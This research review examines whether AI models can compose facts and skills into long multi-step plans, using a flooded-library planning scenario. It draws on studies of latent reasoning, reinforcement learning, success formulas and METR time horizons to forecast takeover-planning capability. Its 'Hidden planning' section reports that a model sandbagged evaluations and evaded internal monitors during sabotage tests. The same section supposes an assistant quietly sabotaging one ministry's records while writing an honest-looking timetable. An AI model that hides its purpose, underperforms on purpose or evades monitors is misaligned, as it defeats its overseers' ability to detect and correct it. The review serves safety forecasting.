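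This may also explain the Nadia case, which Balesni and colleagues left unexplained. People have written a lot about programming languages, so Scala's creator may have appeared as the second step in many sentences. If so, a model can combine two facts without writing out the steps even if it has never read about that combination, but it needs practice at using the second fact as a second step. Kong, Liu and colleagues' result about practising the joins between operations is consistent with this.

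Venuto and Venuto (2026), in *Implicit Reasoning in Transformers*, closed the gap completely in an ordinary small network by changing only its training text, so the obstacle isn't a permanent limit of the network design. They showed the network each isolated fact a second time, with a meaningless filler symbol before it that moved the fact into the position of a second step. This worked only if the network also saw two-hop examples about other facts, and saw those other facts in the same shifted format. Ordinary writing contains no such filler, but may sometimes put facts in similar positions by chance.

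The other remedy is to change the network so that information passes through the same layers twice. In such a looped network, the knowledge in the lower layers is available again for the second look-up. Zhang and colleagues found that looping solved the problem in their experiments. But Zhang and Chen (2026) found in *Latent Fact Composition under Next-Token Training* that a plain looped network answered at most 1.2% of the hard questions when it had far fewer two-hop examples for each fact.

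Zhang and Chen then designed looped networks that feed the intermediate answer into the second pass as if it were a word. Two of their three designs became almost perfect when training scored only the final answer. But when trained to predict every word, as real language models are, the most successful design peaked at 78% on average and then got worse, even though it could still recall both facts. *Physics of Language Models* (2026), a study of network designs, makes the general point that a design may be able to perform a computation it never learns in training.

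Reasoning through longer chains without writing out the steps is also harder to learn. In *Language models can learn implicit multi-hop reasoning*, Yao, Du and colleagues trained small networks on chains of two, three and four hops. The number of layers needed grew steadily with the length of the chain, and the amount of training data needed grew exponentially.

All of these networks are tiny compared with Gemini 3 Pro or Astra, so the explanations are better evidence of why joining facts silently is hard to learn than of how well the best models can do it. Subramani suspects that Astra's improvement comes from looping, which would give it several chances to look up facts, but the machine-learning writer Sebastian Raschka treats reports about Astra's design as rumours. If looping is the reason, a design change could suddenly raise the limit on silent joining, and forecasts based on older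 models' scores would miss it.

### Skills learned apart

A plan combines skills as well as facts. *When Skills Fail to Compose* (2026) tested skills that models had learned separately. The researchers stored each skill as a small block of learned numbers placed in front of the input, without changing the model itself. One skill moved the first digit of a number to the end, turning 26647378 into 66473782. Another swapped neighbouring digits in pairs, which would turn that result into 66747328. Other skills edited a name or a total in a record.

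When the researchers gave a model two of these blocks and asked for the final result in one call, average accuracy was at most 7.6% on every model they tested. When they ran the first skill and passed its output to a second call with the other skill, accuracy was between 88.2% and 100%. The 88.2% figure includes a training run that failed to teach one skill, and it rises to 98.1% without that run. The models could therefore carry out both skills separately but rarely combined them in one call. The second call added both computation and a written intermediate result, so the experiment can't show which mattered more.

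The skills weren't interchangeable either. In a further experiment, the researchers trained each skill alongside particular partners, and two of the models then combined it with those partners correctly 98.0% and 95.3% of the time. When the researchers replaced the partners with newly trained blocks that performed the same operations and worked at least 90% of the time alone, accuracy fell to 12.7% and 0.5%. The models had apparently learned to combine particular blocks rather than the operations those blocks performed. In the library case, this would be like a railway planner who can work with one conservation expert but not with another who gives identical advice.

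We can infer little about the leading models from these results. The largest model in the study had 7 billion parameters, and the skills were artificial. Developers normally train a model on many subjects together, which should make its skills fit together better than separately trained blocks do. The study's skills also combined very well with operations that were included when the models were trained on those skills.

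One result may carry over more easily because the test used written instructions instead of learned blocks. When two edits changed different parts of a record, giving the 7-billion-parameter model both sets of instructions in one call worked about as well as using two calls for 16 of 18 pairs. But the edits still interfered in all six pairs where both changed the total and their order mattered. A harness can split the work over several calls, which helps most when steps depend on one another, as many do in a difficult plan.

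### Rebuilding what the text leaves out

A model can also infer a fact that no training document states by combining indirect evidence from many documents. In *Connecting the Dots*, Treutlein and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned models on the distances between known cities and a city identified only by a code name. A model could then say that the unknown city was Paris and use this to answer other questions about it, with no examples in the prompt and no written reasoning. Models fine-tuned only on the outcomes of individual coin tosses could say whether the coin was biased, and models fine-tuned only on a function's inputs and outputs could write its definition.

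Models can do this even though they fail to join two invented facts, probably because most of the joining happens during training. Treating the code name more like "Paris" makes each distance easier to predict, so thousands of small adjustments all change the model in the same direction. The model then doesn't have to join hundreds of distances when it answers.

A model might recover some unrecorded knowledge this way. For example, years of delivery records could imply which depot managers keep their word. A model is less likely to recover a complete plan for taking power, because no single hidden plan would make thousands of ordinary documents easier to predict. Treutlein and colleagues also found the ability unreliable, especially when smaller models had to infer something complicated.

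Researchers can remove a subject from the training text to test whether models rebuild the missing knowledge. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) filtered out material related to biological threats and then trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch. The models lacked the knowledge the researchers had tried to remove, with no visible loss of unrelated abilities. Teaching it to them afterwards was difficult, even with 10,000 training steps on 300 million tokens (words or pieces of words) about the subject. But the models could use the same information when it was in the prompt, for example in the results from a search tool.

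So models of this size did not work out the missing biology from the biology they still had. This gives some support to removing accounts of coups from training text as a safeguard against takeover planning. But the comparison is imperfect, because many biological facts come from experiments and can't be deduced from a textbook. Combining railway timetables with bargaining depends less on facts of that kind, so a model could more plausibly work out how to do it. The leading models are also far better than these small ones at combining what they know. And a planner with a search tool could get around the safeguard by reading a history of coups.

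### Hidden planning

Most of these failures disappear when a model can write out the intermediate steps. GPT-4o could name the birthplace of an invented person's spouse only after writing the spouse's name. People normally ask for long plans in writing, and models normally write out their reasoning when producing them. The limits on latent reasoning therefore do little to stop a model from planning, though they make it harder to plan without leaving a written record.

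Subramani guesses that a takeover would take "a lot of hops", but has no specific estimate. The library case suggests why there would be so many, since the depot's unloading limit alone changed the deadline, the promises and the payments. A model that could chain four or five facts without writing out the steps might follow one of these consequences all the way through, but it would have much more trouble keeping all of them consistent over eight days. An agent that works for days usually depends on written notes, which its owners can read.

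But a model could hide its purpose without hiding a whole plan. Suppose the librarian's AI assistant had the goal of losing one ministry's records in the flood. It could write out an honest timetable, with every written step useful to the librarian, and silently decide to put those records on the last train. That decision might take only two unwritten steps, working out which train is most likely to miss the deadline and identifying the records.

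*Capable yet Parsimonious* (2026) suggests that newer models may be better able to join facts without writing out the steps. It found that Astra works out elementary steps internally and writes down only the crucial ones. This saves effort and need not involve deception, but it gives a monitor less to read. OpenAI reported that Astra had more control over its written reasoning than GPT-5.6 Sol and was less likely to include incriminating information in it. When testers pushed Astra to evade monitoring, it could deliberately do badly in evaluations without being detected, and it sometimes got past OpenAI's internal monitors during sabotage tasks.

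The testers mostly told the model to evade the monitors, so those tests measured its ability to evade them more than its tendency to. OpenAI reports that Astra was less likely overall than Sol to break security and safety restrictions. OpenAI also saw no sign that Astra hid reasoning in ordinary-looking text, and inferred that the risk of evasion may be largely limited to tasks that need little reasoning. A model that learned to hide its reasoning this way could write out a long plan and still conceal it, and the limit on how many facts it can join without writing out the steps would no longer offer much protection.

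## Whether training on the parts teaches the whole

A model that writes out its reasoning can use its skills one at a time, which avoids most of the difficulty of combining facts without writing out the steps. It still has to recognize that a problem needs several skills and work out how they fit together, which it may never have practised if it learned each skill separately.

RL could supply that practice, but researchers disagree about how much it adds. Some think it can build combined skills that the model lacked, while others think it only makes the model's existing abilities more reliable. If RL adds nothing new, a model's training text largely determines which plans it could produce. If RL builds new skills, a model could learn to combine skills on harmless tasks and later use that ability to form a plan that no text contains.

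### Counting attempts

Much of the dispute turns on *pass@k*, the chance that at least one of *k* attempts at a problem succeeds. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability *p*, then

pass@*k* = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*.

A model that solves a problem once in a thousand attempts has a pass@1 of 0.1% but a pass@1024 of about 64%. So a high score with many attempts suggests that the model could already produce the solution, even if only rarely.

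In 2025 Yang Yue and colleagues used this measure to compare models before and after RL. The trained models often did better with only a few attempts, but the gap narrowed as the number of attempts grew. Yue and colleagues concluded that RL mostly makes models more likely to give answers they would already have found with enough attempts.

With unlimited attempts almost any model would solve almost any problem, so the result depends on how many attempts researchers allow. The measure is also useful only if somebody can pick out the successful attempt. A programmer can run a thousand programs and keep the one that works, but nobody planning to take power could try a thousand plans. A rise from one success in a hundred to nine in ten would therefore matter enormously to them, although pass@1024 would be almost 100% in both cases. RL could make a useless planner dangerous even if it only strengthens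 what the model could already do.

### Nested functions

Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, tested whether RL can teach a model to combine skills it learned separately. They wrote 25 small functions that change a string of letters and gave them meaningless names such as "func_16". A Llama model with 8 billion parameters first worked out each function's results with the definition in its prompt. The researchers then trained it on its own correct answers with the definitions removed, so that it had to remember what each function did. They did not show it the definitions again after that.

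One of the functions removes repeated neighbouring letters, another doubles every letter, and a third deletes vowels. If the model removes repeats from "balloon" and then doubles the letters, it gets "balon" and then "bbaalloonn". In the opposite order, it gets "bbaalllloooonn" and then "balon". A model that knows both functions perfectly can therefore still fail by applying only one of them or using the wrong order. Deleting the vowels from "bbaalloonn" makes this a three-function problem, with the answer "bbllnn".

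For the second stage of training, the researchers split the functions into two groups. They trained the model on one group and tested it on combinations from the other, so it had never practised the combinations in the test.

| Second stage of training | Accuracy with two functions | Accuracy with three functions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| RL on single functions | below 25% | near zero |
| RL on pairs of functions | 64% | 27% |
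| Imitating its own correct answers on pairs | 15% | at most 2.6% |

After RL on single functions, the model solved about 90% of single-function problems, so it could apply each function. It failed on combinations mostly because it didn't treat them as combinations. On three-function problems, more than half of its answers ignored the nesting altogether. After RL on pairs it never made that mistake, and most of its remaining errors came from misapplying a single function. RL on pairs also raised accuracy on four-function problems from 1% to about 15%.

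The benefit even carried over to a different task. In the number game Countdown, players use arithmetic on given numbers to reach a target. For example, they can make 99 from 95, 14 and 18 with 95 + 18 − 14. None of the models had any RL on Countdown. One that had learned only the basics of the game by imitation solved about 17% of three-number puzzles. Adding RL on single string functions raised this to around 20%, and adding RL that included pairs of string functions raised it to 35%. A model that had practised nesting string functions but had never learned the basics of Countdown failed completely. The benefit also faded quickly on harder puzzles, and the best model solved only about 6% of those with four numbers.

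Yuan and colleagues then looked at pass@k separately for each level of difficulty. On problems with one or two functions, the advantage of the model trained on combinations shrank with more attempts, the same pattern Yue and colleagues had found. With five functions, it grew from 4 percentage points on the first attempt to about 25 with 1,024 attempts. Yuan and colleagues conjecture that earlier studies found no new skills partly because they trained and tested on problems that models could already solve.

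Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026), in *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, point out a weakness in this evidence. The Llama model had already read an enormous amount of text, including computer code full of nested functions, so RL may have amplified an existing ability to combine skills. This objection matters for the theory of RL but much less for takeover risk, because any worrying model will have read the same kind of text.

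### When nothing succeeds, nothing is learned

In mathematics, too, training on separate skills did little to help a model combine them. In *OMEGA*, Sun, Hu and colleagues (2025) used RL to train a 7-billion-parameter model on two mathematical skills at a time, but never on problems that needed both. Accuracy often rose above 69% on the separate skills but barely changed on most combinations.

Yuan and colleagues suggest that this happened because the training never rewarded combining skills. Some of the test problems may also have needed more than the two skills. In one example, the training problems ask for the greatest common divisor of two whole numbers and for the real roots of a polynomial (the real numbers that make it equal zero). The combined problem asks for the greatest common divisor of *x*⁵ + *x*³ − *x*² − 1 and *x*⁴ − 3*x*² − 4. The answer is *x*² + 1, which has no real roots,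 so a model that found all the real roots of both polynomials would find none in common. It would have to factor them some other way or adapt the method for whole numbers to polynomials, and neither training problem teaches either approach directly. Some of the separate skills also stayed weak. On one pattern-matching task, RL raised accuracy only from 6% to 22%.

Two gains were larger, at 7.5 and 15 percentage points, and both were on combinations of closely related skills. Replacing either skill in the training with a similar one reduced the gain substantially, and replacing both often removed it. Sun and colleagues also tried problems where the familiar method fails and a different idea is needed. Accuracy on many of these stayed at zero after RL. Such a model would be unable to produce a power-seeking plan that needed a new idea as well as a new combination of skills, although the model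 tested was small and is now old.

Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman (2026), in *Select and Improve*, disagree more directly with Yuan and colleagues. They trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters on arithmetic with disguised numbers. Some problems asked for the result of a series of operations, and others gave the result and asked for the starting number. A combined problem fed the answer to one part into the next. Two versions of the model learned both types of problem, but only one also saw examples with two parts joined. The researchers then used reinforcement learning to train both versions on problems with three to five parts. The version that had seen two-part examples improved substantially, and the other did not improve.

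The way RL works may explain much of the disagreement. In the method these studies use, the model makes several attempts at the same problem, and training strengthens whatever the successful attempts have and the failed ones lack. If every attempt fails, training has nothing to compare. Yuan and colleagues used 16 attempts per problem and discarded problems on which all 16 failed or all 16 succeeded. If each attempt has a 5% chance of success, at least one of 16 succeeds about 56% of the time. If the chance is 0.1%, this happens less than 2% of the time, so the model learns almost nothing. Pass@16 therefore measures the finished model and also shows how often RL had a success to learn from.

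Yuan and colleagues began with two-part problems, which their model could sometimes solve. Krishnamurthy and colleagues began with problems of at least three parts, which may have been too hard for a model with no practice at combining them. RL on two-part problems might have worked. *Compositional Self-Improvement* (2026) supports this explanation. On chains of four string functions, RL alone left accuracy below 3%. Training first on worked examples of combined functions brought accuracy to about 40%, and RL then raised it to about 50%.

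In *Irreducible Supervision Enables Compositional Generalization in Post-Training*, Ma and Anand (2026) found that models writing small programs learned from worked examples to combine operations. RL preserved this ability but did not extend it to longer combinations. This conflicts with the deeper nesting that Yuan and colleagues found, perhaps because the tasks differed. A handful of examples that allowed no shortcut were enough to teach the skill, while ten times as many that could be solved by a shortcut did not help. By the same reasoning, a history of a war would give a model little practice at combining supply with diplomacy if the model could predict the outcome from the size of the armies.

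RL may do more to teach a model which of its skills to use. Krishnamurthy and colleagues taught one model to solve arithmetic problems both forwards and backwards, but it chose between the two methods at random. On problems longer than those it had learned from, RL raised its accuracy from 47% to 96%, mostly by teaching it which method suited which problem. Models that knew only one method stayed below 60%. RL could therefore help a planner that treats the flooded library as a scheduling problem when it should bargain for more trains, if it already knows how to bargain.

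### Branches that merge

Skills are fairly easy to combine in a chain, because each step needs only the result of the one before. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* compares three levels of difficulty. At the first level, the model repeats one skill, such as inserting numbers into a list. At the second, it chains different skills, such as insertions mixed with deletions. At the third, the work splits into branches that later merge, so a step may need the results of several earlier ones.

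Loading the library's twenty trains one after another is a task of the first kind. Packing a consignment, loading it and unloading it at the depot is a task of the second kind. Drawing up the timetable is a task of the third kind, because it depends on what the transport ministry, the depot and the conservators have each agreed to.

The researchers used RL to train some copies of a 4-billion-parameter model on single steps and others on whole tasks, for the same number of training steps. All the training problems were small, but the test included larger ones. Training on single steps helped slightly when the task repeated one skill, and hardly at all when it mixed two. When the task had merging branches, every copy could do the single steps almost perfectly, but the copies trained only on single steps soon scored almost zero on whole tasks as the tasks grew. The copies trained on whole tasks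 did much better, though they also got much worse on larger problems.

Training carried over much more easily from whole tasks to single steps than the reverse. Copies trained on whole tasks generally did about as well on single steps as copies trained only on single steps. A small experiment with software tools showed the same pattern. Training on requests that needed several tools also prepared the model for requests that needed one, but training on one-tool requests did not prepare it well for those that needed several.

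The researchers explain this with a limit on how often a model can fail:

chance of failing a whole task ≤ *C* × *ε*.

Here *ε* is the model's error rate on single steps in training. The factor *C* depends on the number of steps and on how common each situation is in whole tasks compared with single-step training. Suppose a task has ten steps and *ε* is 1%. If every situation is equally common in both, *C* is 10 and the model fails at most 10% of the time. If one situation is five times as common in whole tasks as it was in training, *C* is at least 50, and the limit on failures rises to at least 50%. If a situation never came up in training, there is no limit.

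Tasks with branches produce such situations. Several steps may be ready at once, and the model has to choose one and remember the others, a choice that single-step exercises never offer. The librarian has the same problem when deciding which ministry to approach first. No amount of practice at bargaining with one ministry at a time would guarantee that a model could choose between them and remember the ones it had put off.

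### What models learn first

Some combinations are harder than others with the same number of steps. In *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, Park, Kaur and Arora (2025) used RL to train models on Countdown puzzles with three or four numbers. They sorted the solutions by structure to distinguish new kinds of combination from longer versions of familiar ones.

In one experiment, researchers removed from training every puzzle built on the pattern A/B + C, including four-number extensions such as A/B + C + D. Before RL, the model could write such expressions but very rarely used them on puzzles that needed them, even with 512 times as many attempts as in training. RL on the remaining puzzles taught it to use the missing pattern, first with three numbers and then with four. This is good evidence of compositional generalization, because the model had practised combining operations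 but never in that arrangement.

The models learned balanced solutions first, those that split into two equal halves. They had the most trouble when the complicated part came last. With the numbers 8, 3, 8 and 3 and a target of 24, one solution is 8 ÷ (3 − 8 ÷ 3). A model that writes this from left to right has to commit to dividing 8 before it has written out the divisor, which equals one third. Among solutions whose main operation was division, the smallest model was right 88% of the time when it used a balanced form, 77% when the complicated part came first and 61% when it came last. The difficulty shrank with model size, and the largest model, with 7 billion parameters, was right 91%, 83% and 80% of the time.

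In many plans, the right choice at an early step depends on the outcome of later ones. The librarian must request a specific number of trains before working out how many the depot can unload, and the request is a good one only if the later negotiation has a particular result. A model can reduce this problem by working backwards in its notes before choosing an early step, but it first has to identify that the plan requires this.

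Abdulsalam and colleagues could follow the learning more closely because they created all of their network's training text. They trained a small network from scratch to simplify strings of symbols by fixed rules. If one rule turns "ae" into "c" and another turns "bc" into "a", the network can simplify "bae" to "bc" and then to "a". During RL, they rewarded it only for reaching the right final symbol in the proper format. They also limited the length of its answers so that it could not solve the harder problems one rule at a time.

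RL first made the network better at using single rules. After about 5,000 rounds of training, it began to merge rules that it had always used in succession, going straight from "bae" to "a", and by about 12,500 rounds these merged steps outnumbered the single ones. Later still, it began to apply independent rules in parallel within one step. Before RL, the network solved none of the problems in the two hardest groups, even with 1,024 attempts at each. Afterwards, it could solve problems in both groups within 16 attempts, so RL probably did more than help it choose among answers it already gave.

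But RL succeeded only when the network had seen simplifying steps one after another in its earlier training, though it had never seen a merged step. When it had seen simplifying steps about as often but more scattered among other steps, it learned to merge them much less well. The network needed some experience of using rules in sequence as well as practice at each one.

The experiment also suggests why imitation did so much worse than RL in the string-function study. A model that imitates its own successful answers copies everything in them, including mistakes that happened not to matter. RL also uses failed attempts, so it can weaken habits that are more common in failed than in successful attempts at the same problem. Abdulsalam and colleagues found that their network picked up many more invalid shortcuts from imitation than from RL.

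A repeat of the main test used a general language model with 4 billion parameters, which had to simplify logic circuits under a word limit too tight for removing one element at a time. After reinforcement learning, the model solved 57 of 160 circuits within 16 attempts, while the same model before training rarely solved any with 1,024 attempts. The trained model also used one simplification that nobody had demonstrated and training had never required, and got it right on 7 of 9 circuits. That simplification was closely related to ones it had practised, so this was a modest step beyond training.

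### Practice on other combinations

Most of these experiments suggest that a model usually needs some practice at combining skills, but that the practice need not include the combination it will eventually face. The models in the string-function study trained on pairs of functions and then managed combinations of three and four. Park and colleagues' models learned a pattern missing from their training puzzles by practising on puzzles that used other patterns. The earlier results from Zhao and colleagues' Skill-Mix training also support this, as do those from Kong and colleagues, who borrowed their string functions from Yuan and colleagues.

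A model that had learned strategy, logistics and negotiation separately, and had never practised combining skills, would probably be bad at assembling them into a plan. No leading model learns that way. Its training text often combines subjects, and developers already train models on combined tasks in software, research and business. To fix a fault in a large program, for instance, a model has to read unfamiliar code, guess the cause, change several files consistently and test the result. Developers can also create combined tasks from existing ones. *Composition-RL* (2026) joins existing problems into harder ones whose answers a program can still check.

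Removing accounts of coups from the training text is therefore a weaker safeguard, because a model that never read about a coup would still get plenty of practice at combining skills for other purposes. Developers could remove that practice too, but the model would then lose much of what customers pay for.

It is less clear that the practice would carry over to strategy against opponents. String functions and Countdown look very different, but both are short puzzles with answers that a program can check, and even between them the benefit was limited. None of these experiments had an opponent. When a model repairs a program, the parts it has finished stay finished, and nobody changes the tests to defeat it. A minister who sees what the librarian plans to do next may withdraw a promise made the day before. A model could become very good at combining skills in software without learning to check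 whether an earlier agreement still holds.

Researchers could test this harmlessly with the flooded library. They would take three copies of a model that had passed separate tests of strategy, logistics and negotiation, and give each the same amount of further RL. One copy would practise single skills. Another would practise combined tasks without opponents, such as software projects. The third would practise combined tasks against opponents, in games unrelated to libraries or trains. Each copy would then have to save the books while a nearby museum competed for the same trains. In one version, the museum would follow a fixed schedule of requests. In the other, it would change its requests in response to the library's.

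If the copy trained on software did better than the copy trained on single skills only when the museum's schedule was fixed, its practice at combining skills would not have carried over to planning against an opponent. If it did better in both versions, ordinary commercial training would already be teaching part of what a power-seeking plan requires. If only the copy trained on games could handle a museum that reacted, developers would have reason to be more careful with training on games than with training on software. The researchers should score first attempts separately from pass@k, because a library that loses its trains to the museum cannot try again.

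## Whether short combinations grow into long plans

A plan to save the flooded library might have ten steps, from agreeing a timetable to unloading the last train, but most of the experiments on combining skills used five or fewer. A longer plan gives a model more chances to fail, and how much that matters depends on how reliable the model is at each step.

The formula that Dziri and colleagues applied to long calculations also applies to plans. If all *k* steps must succeed, and each succeeds independently with probability *p*, the plan succeeds with probability *p*^*k*.

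| Success rate on each step | All of 10 steps | All of 30 steps |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 80% | 11% | 0.1% |
| 90% | 35% | 4% |
| 95% | 60% | 21% |
| 98% | 82% | 55% |

A model that gets each step right 80% of the time would complete a ten-step plan only about 11% of the time. To have an even chance, it would need to get each step right 93% of the time, or 99.3% for a plan of a hundred steps. Models therefore become able to complete whole plans later than they become able to do the individual steps, and that ability improves more abruptly. When the success rate on single steps rises from 90% to 98%, the chance of completing all ten rises from about 35% to 82%.

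How sudden this would be in calendar time depends on how fast errors fall. Suppose the error rate on each step starts at 20% and halves every six months. After a year, the chance of completing the ten-step plan rises from 11% to 60%. The thirty-step plan is only at 21% by then, but reaches 47% six months later. Doubling the number of steps requires roughly one more halving of the error rate to keep the same chance of success, so a plan ten times as long would reach that chance only about 20 months later. If errors keep falling at a steady rate, length is a smaller obstacle than the table suggests.

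The same arithmetic bears on whether people would see failed takeover attempts before a successful one. If a model tried a ten-step plan whenever it could, with an 80% chance of success at each step, it would fail about eight times on average before it succeeded. With a 98% chance at each step, the first attempt would probably work. So people can rely on seeing failures first only if models try while their chances are still poor, and a model that could estimate its chances might wait. Early failures may also be hard to recognize. With an 80% chance at each step, nearly half of attempts would end within the first three steps, when they might look like ordinary mistakes.

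Testers can measure how reliably models complete single steps of harmless tasks and calculate how reliably they would complete longer ones, provided that the formula relating the two is roughly right. They can do this before any model tries to plan a takeover.

### Repairs, alternatives and opponents

None of the formula's assumptions holds exactly. The table below changes one assumption at a time for a ten-step plan. The success rate per step averages 80%, except in the last row, where it starts at 80%.

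| Change to the assumptions | Chance of completing the plan |
| --- | --- |
| None | 11% |
| The model notices half of its failures and retries those steps once | 28% |
| The model notices all of its failures and retries those steps once | 66% |
| Half of all plans suit the model (98% per step) and half do not (62%) | 41% |
| Opponents lower the success rate by two percentage points after every step | 3% |

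Repairing mistakes raises the chance of success a great deal, but the model has to notice them in time. If *d* is the share of failures it notices, one retry raises the success rate on a step from *p* to *p* + (1 − *p*) × *d* × *p*. The model can discover that a timetable has eighteen trains instead of twenty by counting them, but a minister whom the librarian has offended may say nothing until the day the extra trains are due, when it is too late to try again.

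Alternative routes help too. If the librarian asks both the finance ministry and a private donor to pay the packing crews, and each agrees 80% of the time, at least one will agree 96% of the time, assuming they decide independently. If both would refuse because they think the flood forecast is exaggerated, asking the second adds little.

Failures do less damage when they share a common cause. In the fourth row, the average success rate on a step is still 80%, but the failures are concentrated in plans that the model handles badly, so it completes most of the others. Real failures also cluster this way. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a page from a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, reports that on tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the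 rest.

Clustering also makes retries less useful, because a model that has misunderstood a problem will probably misunderstand it again, and so will its copies. It could also cause a tester who averages results over many kinds of plan to miss the few kinds that a model already handles reliably.

Opponents who adapt lower a long plan's chance of success, since they see more of it with each step. A failed step may also warn them, which makes it harder to retry. Early successes can raise the chance if they bring money or allies that make later steps easier.

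The formula can overestimate success even when there is no opponent. Zhang and colleagues, whose harness hands pieces of a long problem to copies of a model, trained a model that solved a set of 87 tasks 97.5% of the time when it did them separately. They then chained four of these tasks at random, so that each correct answer unlocked the next task, and allowed two attempts at each. The formula predicts a success rate of at least 90% on the whole chain, but the model's rate was 55.2%. The researchers had chosen the 87 tasks because the model was good at them, so 97.5% may be slightly too high. But even a true rate of 95% would predict 81% on the chain.

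The likely reason is that the model worked through all four tasks in one continuous record, which still contained the earlier tasks. When the researchers trained it to hand the remaining tasks to a fresh copy of itself after each answer, it completed 77.5% of the strings. When they only told it to do this, without the training, its score fell to 47.2%.

### How long a task models complete

Researchers can also directly measure how well models complete long tasks. Kwa and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, proposed the *50% time horizon*, the length of task that a model has a 50% chance of completing. Length is the time a human expert needs, and the model may be much faster. To estimate the horizon, METR times people on a set of tasks, runs models on the same tasks, and fits a curve to each model's success rate, which falls as the tasks get longer. GPT-4's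 horizon was about four minutes.

METR does not count a task as long if it splits easily into independent pieces. A thousand one-hour mathematics problems count as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because a thousand people could each solve one. A typical long task is like debugging a complicated system, where each fix reveals new problems that make sense only to someone who remembers what has already failed. Time horizons are therefore fairly good evidence of how well models handle long chains of dependent steps, at least in software.

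METR's original tasks became too easy for the best models, and METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) added much longer tasks and some more open-ended ones. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that, with these additions, recent models such as GPT-6 Astra could finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length was doubling about every 3.6 months. At that pace, it would reach a working year by the middle of 2028.

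The growth rate of time horizons is better established than their exact lengths. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, reported a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The interval was wide because METR then had few very long tasks and often had to guess how long people would need for them. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, found that a plausible systematic error in the human completion times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. An error of that size would change a horizon of one working week to about two working days, or to more than two weeks.

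Multiplying the length of a task by the same factor doesn't always add the same amount of difficulty. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed results on 228 of METR's tasks and found that difficulty for AI hardly rose between two-minute and thirty-minute tasks. A model could therefore progress from three-minute tasks to thirty-minute tasks much more easily than from thirty-minute tasks to five-hour tasks, though both are tenfold increases. A forecast that extends the trend to tasks that take a working year assumes that there is no long stretch of unusually hard tasks before that point.

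A 50% success rate is also far too low for a plan that can be tried only once. If the chance of a fatal mistake were the same in every hour of work, a model with a 40-hour horizon at 50% success would have a horizon of about 13 hours at 80% and 35 minutes at 99%. METR does not report a 99% horizon, because measuring it accurately would take many more tasks.

The larger doubt is whether models can do work that no program can score. In METR's November update, models had to design new tests of AI systems, and METR's staff judged none of the designs useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Both results fit the feedback objection, since the tasks depend on judgement that developers find hard to score in training. Many steps of a plan for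 taking power would depend on such judgement.

Results from ordinary workplaces support the same conclusion. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on real tasks from the research group Epoch AI, and none met Epoch's standard for an employee. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared an estimated METR horizon of 26.7 hours at 80% success with data on how AI performs inside OpenAI and Google. The estimate was 133 times OpenAI's figure and 177 times Google's, which implies horizons of roughly 12 and 9 minutes. Naam derived the 26.7 hours by converting a general capability index into METR's units, and some of the tasks that staff give to AI may be impossible. Those problems could explain part of the gap, but probably not all of a hundredfold difference.

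### Whole projects

The Remote Labor Index, which Mazeika and colleagues introduced in October 2025, tests something closer to complete jobs. It gives AI agents real freelance projects that clients had paid people to do. An agent succeeds on a project only if its result is judged at least as good as the human professional's. The best agent initially succeeded on 2.5% of projects. In November 2026, Anthropic reported in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* that Claude Fable 5.2 had scored 41.3%, against about 21% for both GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5.

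The sixteenfold rise in 13 months, from 2.5% to Anthropic's figure of 41.3%, looks like the abrupt arrival the formula predicts. If every project had ten independent steps, raising the success rate on each step from 69% to 92% would be enough to produce it. Real projects vary, and nobody has measured their steps separately, so this only illustrates how a smaller improvement in each step can produce a large jump in finished work.

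The index covers more kinds of work than METR's software tasks and uses a stricter standard than whether a program runs. But the client wants each project to succeed and has already described what is needed, so the index doesn't test whether a model can complete a plan for taking power that others may try to stop once they have seen part of it.

### How a harness makes a long task look short

If models are reliable only on short, familiar tasks, one remedy is to split a long task into many short ones. The harness that Zhang and colleagues favour has the model write a short program that sends pieces of a long text to other copies of the model and combines their answers. A task ten times as long may need ten times as many calls, but the program and each call stay much the same.

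They compared this harness with three other systems built on the same model. The first was the model alone, with the whole text in its prompt. The second, Pi, resembles commercial coding agents. Like the harness, it keeps the text in a file and can call other copies of the model, but it cannot write a program that calls hundreds of them. The third, CodeAct, can write programs to search the file, but those programs cannot call other copies.

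The researchers trained all four with RL on short versions of six kinds of task and tested them on versions 2 to 64 times as long. The model alone often scored higher than the others in training, but its scores on the long versions did not keep up. The favoured harness learned more slowly, and its scores on long tasks closely followed its scores on short ones. CodeAct also did well on tasks that a program could complete by itself, such as tracing connections through a network, but struggled when the task required reading and understanding every piece. Pi learned habits that worked only on short texts, such as reading a fixed portion of the data or writing out long lists by hand.

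These tasks are long mainly because there is a lot to read. The 64-fold case was a search for a few passages in a text of millions of tokens, which METR would not count as a long task. The experiment shows that a model can apply a method at a much larger scale than it practised, but it is much weaker evidence about whether a model can keep track of fifty decisions that depend on one another.

The harness also has to divide the problem in a suitable way, and this skill transferred poorly to tasks that needed different divisions. On eight harder sets of such tasks, training on the short tasks raised the average score of the stronger of the two models only from 46.1 to 48.5. The researchers then gave Claude Opus 5.5 examples from each set and had it work out a good division and invent practice tasks that used the same one. Training on example solutions to these practice tasks raised the average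 to 58.5.

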